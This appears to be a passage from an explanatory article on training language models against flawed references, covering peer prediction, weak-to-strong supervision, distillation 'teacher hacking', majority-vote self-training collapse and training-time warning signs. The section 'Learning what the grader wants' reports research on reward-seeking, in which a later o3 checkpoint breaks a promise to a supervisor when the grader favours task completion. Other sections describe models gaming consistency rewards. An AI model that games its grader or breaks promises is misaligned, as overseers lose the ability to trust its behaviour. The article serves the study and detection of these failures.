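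The method helped mainly where the judges already knew a good deal. After ten rounds, their majority vote was right on 70.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative in the study, and on 87.0% of a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, it was right on only 22.5%. That beat the alternatives but was below the 25% expected from random guessing.

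Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, because the judges process the questions separately. Separate processing doesn't make errors independent, as the correlations between judges from different developers showed.

Peer prediction can also score texts such as reviews and summaries. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) builds on Miller and colleagues' idea and scores a written review by how well it predicts another reviewer's text. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a judge model the simpler question of whether two texts, such as summaries, come from the same source document. Some pairs do, and others are deliberately mismatched. The score is the share of true pairs that the judge accepts plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus 1.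 If the judge accepts 80% of the true pairs and rejects 70% of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.5.

The score estimates a form of mutual information, which should make it hard to manipulate. Robertson and Koyejo tested this by altering the texts in ways meant to fool the scoring. Their method still distinguished faithful from problematic texts, achieving 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges asked directly about quality achieved 0.54 to 0.67.

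Writers can still defeat the method by adding details that identify the source without improving the text. If two summaries quote a report's title and date, the judge will easily match them even if neither describes the findings. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) offers a partial remedy. Its method scores a text by the information it shares with another text of uncertain quality, and can exclude whatever both could have taken from superficial features. If the title and date are excluded, the score depends only on the rest of the summary.

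A similar correction can expose crowdworkers who submit a chatbot's labels as their own work. Two workers who copy the same chatbot always agree, so ordinary peer prediction would pay them well. The employer can instead collect the chatbot's labels first, then measure agreement separately within each group of items that the chatbot labeled the same way. The copiers' answers never vary within a group, so one copier's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and neither earns anything. Two workers who actually read the items will sometimes both depart from the chatbot's label, and they earn a reward when they do. The employer has to guess which chatbot the workers used, and the correction is less effective if that chatbot's labels often differ from the ones the employer collected.

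## What happens when a model is trained to match the reference

Training uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model, over many small updates, to score higher, whereas a test leaves the model unchanged. A fault in the reference that would lower a good model's test score by a few marks can therefore change what the model learns to say.

Suppose a reference is right on 90% of questions. A model that is always right earns 90% of the available reward, while one that reproduces the reference, mistakes included, earns all of it. Training doesn't lead straight to the copy, though. At first, most of the unearned reward lies in questions that the reference gets right, so training mainly makes the model more accurate. Once the model gets nearly all of those right, the reference's mistakes are the only source of further reward. With invented figures, a run might go like this:

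| Stage | Right where the reference is right | Repeats the reference's mistakes | Corrects the reference's mistakes | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 10% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Midway | 98% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Midway, the model is more accurate than its reference. If training continues to the end, it loses that advantage while its reward keeps rising.

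A developer can keep the midway model by stopping training early, but a run may also stay at that point because the reference's mistakes are too irregular to learn. If a reference errs at random on 10% of questions, its most likely answer to any new question is still the right one, so even a model trained only for agreement scores best by answering correctly. But if a mistake follows a rule, such as giving each state's largest city as its capital, a model can learn it from a few examples and apply it everywhere. A model that learned the capitals beforehand is slower to pick up the reference's mistakes, because its knowledge already fits most of the labels and it needs extra training to learn the exceptions.

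### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because they expected people to have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. After training it on true labels, they had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

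(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

Models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperformed the weaker model. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

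The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which, as with an answer key, is a sign of shared errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. It can't have been memorising repeated examples, so it must have been learning patterns in the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required true labels.

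Burns and colleagues' best remedy on language tasks was to add a confidence term to the training objective, which otherwise pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. The term strengthens the answer the student already favours. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The term also reinforces confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it depends on the student being more capable than its supervisor.

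Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that human supervisors may be easier to imitate than small models, because the text that models train on teaches them much more about how people think and err than about a small model's errors. Later theory supports the advice to stop early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

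### Getting closer to the teacher and further from the truth

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for each next word. The teacher is usually larger, and developers use distillation to get much of its ability at a lower running cost. They can measure how far the student is from the teacher, but not how far it is from the ideal that the teacher only approximates.

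Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, measured how far a student model's probabilities were from its teacher's and from those of a third model, the oracle, which stood for the truth. They trained the teacher on the oracle's responses and the student on the teacher's. In one experiment, the models summarised news articles.

When the student made up to 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's responses, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved away from the oracle. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves only on its training examples, because the student also got closer to the teacher on validation data.

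A developer without an oracle can look for signs of teacher hacking in the student's distance from the teacher. On a log-log plot against training time, that distance fell along a straight line when responses were freshly generated, but with a fixed dataset it departed from the line when teacher hacking began. However, a developer can't tell from this distance how severe the hacking is. When Tiapkin and colleagues used a fifth of the prompts and five responses to each, the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle.

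Generating new responses from either the teacher or the student for every batch prevented the problem, and so did stopping after one to three passes through the data. If the responses must be fixed in advance, it helps to use more varied prompts or collect several responses to each prompt.

Training on the student's own text also has risks. The student writes a response, and training compares the student's and teacher's predictions for each next word. The student can therefore lower the measured distance between them by writing text that is easy to predict. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that repeating a passage 16 times cut the distance by a factor of 63 with no improvement in reasoning. Whether training goes wrong in this way depends on which student is paired with which teacher. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points, while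 another learned to favour a narrow set of defective responses that its teacher rated highly.

A student model can also lose useful behaviour that its teacher lacks. In a common form of distillation, each update changes a word's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the student gives a useful action a probability of 36% and the teacher gives it 5%, the update makes the action less likely, even if it has just solved the task. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) measured this effect in models that carry out tasks in several steps. The student's average probability for successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 36% to 12% within five updates. At first the training fixed more of the student's mistakes than it caused, but the losses later exceeded the gains.

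High agreement is a doubtful goal even when the teacher is good. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the method with the highest task success, 54%, also had the lowest agreement with the teacher, 57% against 63% to 78% for the others. It used about three times as much text from the teacher, so the comparison between methods isn't fair, but it does show that higher success can occur with lower agreement.

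### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also supply its own reference. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. After each update, the improved model answers the questions again to produce new labels, so the labels can improve too. The training uses no true answers, and it can use the same questions the model will be tested on.

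Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. Its score on GPQA, a hard science test, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On all of the tests shown, a single answer from the trained model was right more often than the original model's majority vote, so the training did more than teach the model to always give its old majority answer.

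Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose 11 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, four are right and the other 49 give scattered wrong answers. The 49 correctly earn nothing, so 77% of the rewards are correct. But the only responses that earn a reward are wrong, so the share of correct rewards can't be the whole explanation.

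Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Every question in a batch changes the same model, and in the batches they measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so the effect of training depends on the sum of the updates. Updates from correct labels have a common direction, and that common part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. Errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 64 questions to 256 multiplies the common part by four and the summed errors by two.

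To test this, they corrupted the rewards on about 20% of responses and compared the expected update with the one from true labels. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Random corruption left the figure at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they corrupted the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. At about 30%, random corruption still did no harm, while the rule made the update point slightly away from the right direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones in all five models tested.

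After 20 updates, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive updates had a small common component, so they built up slightly faster than random errors would.

### When consistency rises and accuracy falls

This kind of training can fail badly in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with majority votes on three sets of maths problems. On two of them, it peaked at about the same accuracy as a model trained on true answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of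 the question, which earned the maximum reward because the reward depends only on consistency.

The small batches may have made matters worse. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update, while Wilson and colleagues used 256 and argued that errors cancel out across a batch. If they are right, more of the errors remain uncancelled in a small batch. But larger batches wouldn't remove errors that follow a common rule, such as giving the same answer to every question.

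*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward it tested that came from the model's own votes or confidence. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on what the model knew before training. The paper's theory explains why. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, training makes it more common, and it wins more easily the next time. The model can avoid this only if training on other questions changes its answer before the wrong one takes hold. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, a small model trained on competition problems it could barely solve. Nearly all the labels were wrong, the top answer's share of the votes approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

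The failure can spread to kinds of question not in the training data. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers to questions about bar, line and scatter charts. Its accuracy on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which it had not trained on, fell by 8 to 19 points across five runs.

He and colleagues report that training on small datasets avoids collapse, even when the initial majority answer to every problem is wrong, although more data usually makes training safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests this is because the pressure to give every problem the same answer comes from interactions between problems and grows with their number.

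Another precaution is to give less weight to close votes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that as the top answer's vote count fell, its chance of being right fell almost linearly. This weighting helps only while confidence tracks correctness, because after a collapse every vote is nearly unanimous. Checks from outside the model, such as running a calculation in code, don't have this weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to stop a popular wrong answer from becoming the label.

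### Choosing labels that predict one another

While a majority vote compares a model's answers to one question, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels, across many questions, that predict one another well. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels all the data, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "correct". It then divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains the model on the labels of all the others, uses the trained model to relabel that part, and repairs contradictions again. After several rounds, it trains the final model on the resulting labels.

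An isolated mistake tends to disappear in this process, because the other labels don't predict it. Repairing contradictions also guards against labeling every answer "correct", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but uninformative. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched training on true labels.

The method can only bring out distinctions that the pretrained model already makes. If a company wants its chatbot to follow an unusual house style, unlabelled examples won't convey that, and labels for some more familiar quality will predict one another better. Like majority voting, the method copes with irregular errors but fails on errors that follow a rule, such as a misconception that runs through the pretraining text. If the model always treats the largest city as the capital, its labels for 50 states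 will be consistent with one another, and nothing will lead the algorithm to change the wrong ones.

### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases so far, the model has learned the reference's mistakes as if they were facts. A capable model might instead know the right answer, predict that the grader will reward a different one, and give that one. On the question about four stars, it would work out the right answer, 2 − √2, guess that the key mistakenly gives −√2, and answer −√2.

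A model that aims to be right and one that aims to please the grader act alike whenever the grader is right, so behaviour alone seldom distinguishes them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which state that the grader prefers one thing and users or the developer prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour follows the preferences attributed to the grader, the more the model is seeking reward. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

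The researchers applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Most of the preferences concerned harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the developer and European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed much less during training, so later versions weren't simply more responsive to the documents.

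In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said the developer's preference was the opposite of the grader's. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what the documents said the grader would reward. A developer who tested it with a grader that rewarded honesty would have found it much more honest than the early version.

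The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. After training on either set of documents, both versions broke about as many promises as before or fewer, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. But a separate check supports the method. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained until it cheated on coding tests. On one style preference, the grader's supposed wishes shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

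### Warning signs during training

The most useful precaution is to keep a set of questions with carefully checked answers out of training. The developer regularly scores the model on them twice, once against the reference and once against the checked answers. Suppose the reference is 90% accurate, and agreement with it rises by five points while accuracy stays flat. The two scores can differ only on the 10% of questions that the reference gets wrong, so on those questions, the rate at which the model repeats the reference's mistakes, minus the rate at which it corrects them, must have risen by 50 points. In a set of 300 questions, the reference would get about 30 wrong, which is enough to detect a change that large.

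With majority-vote rewards, we can compare the average reward with checked accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the gap between them grew from 9 to 15 points when the model trained on its own votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 points when it trained on true labels. The reward rose almost as fast in both runs, so a rising reward alone is little evidence of whether the gap is growing.

The other main sign is a shrinking variety of answers, which developers can detect without checked answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the top answer's share of the votes on each question and how often the top answer has changed over recent updates. If the share nears 100% and the changes stop, the model has settled on an answer, which may be right or wrong. This happens in healthy training too, so developers should also count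 distinct answers across questions, since a hundred unrelated maths problems should not all have the same solution. On yes/no questions, they can watch for one answer taking over, as happened when a model trained on part of its truth serum score came to give every question the same answer.

Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable check. After the collapse described by Shafayat and colleagues, the text was obvious nonsense, but *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose reasoning stayed mostly coherent while they inserted the same kind of consistent wrong answer at the end. It is easier to automatically monitor how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. On DAPO, this distance jumped suddenly at the same time as the collapse.

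None of these signs would reveal a model that gives the reference's answer even when it is wrong, as long as the reference is right on the checked questions. To detect this, the developer can include checked questions on which the reference is known to be wrong and see whether the model's answers move towards the reference's mistakes. If they do, the remedy is to go back to the saved version with the highest accuracy on the checked questions, then measure that version on a second checked set. The second set is needed because choosing the best of many versions inflates its score on the first.
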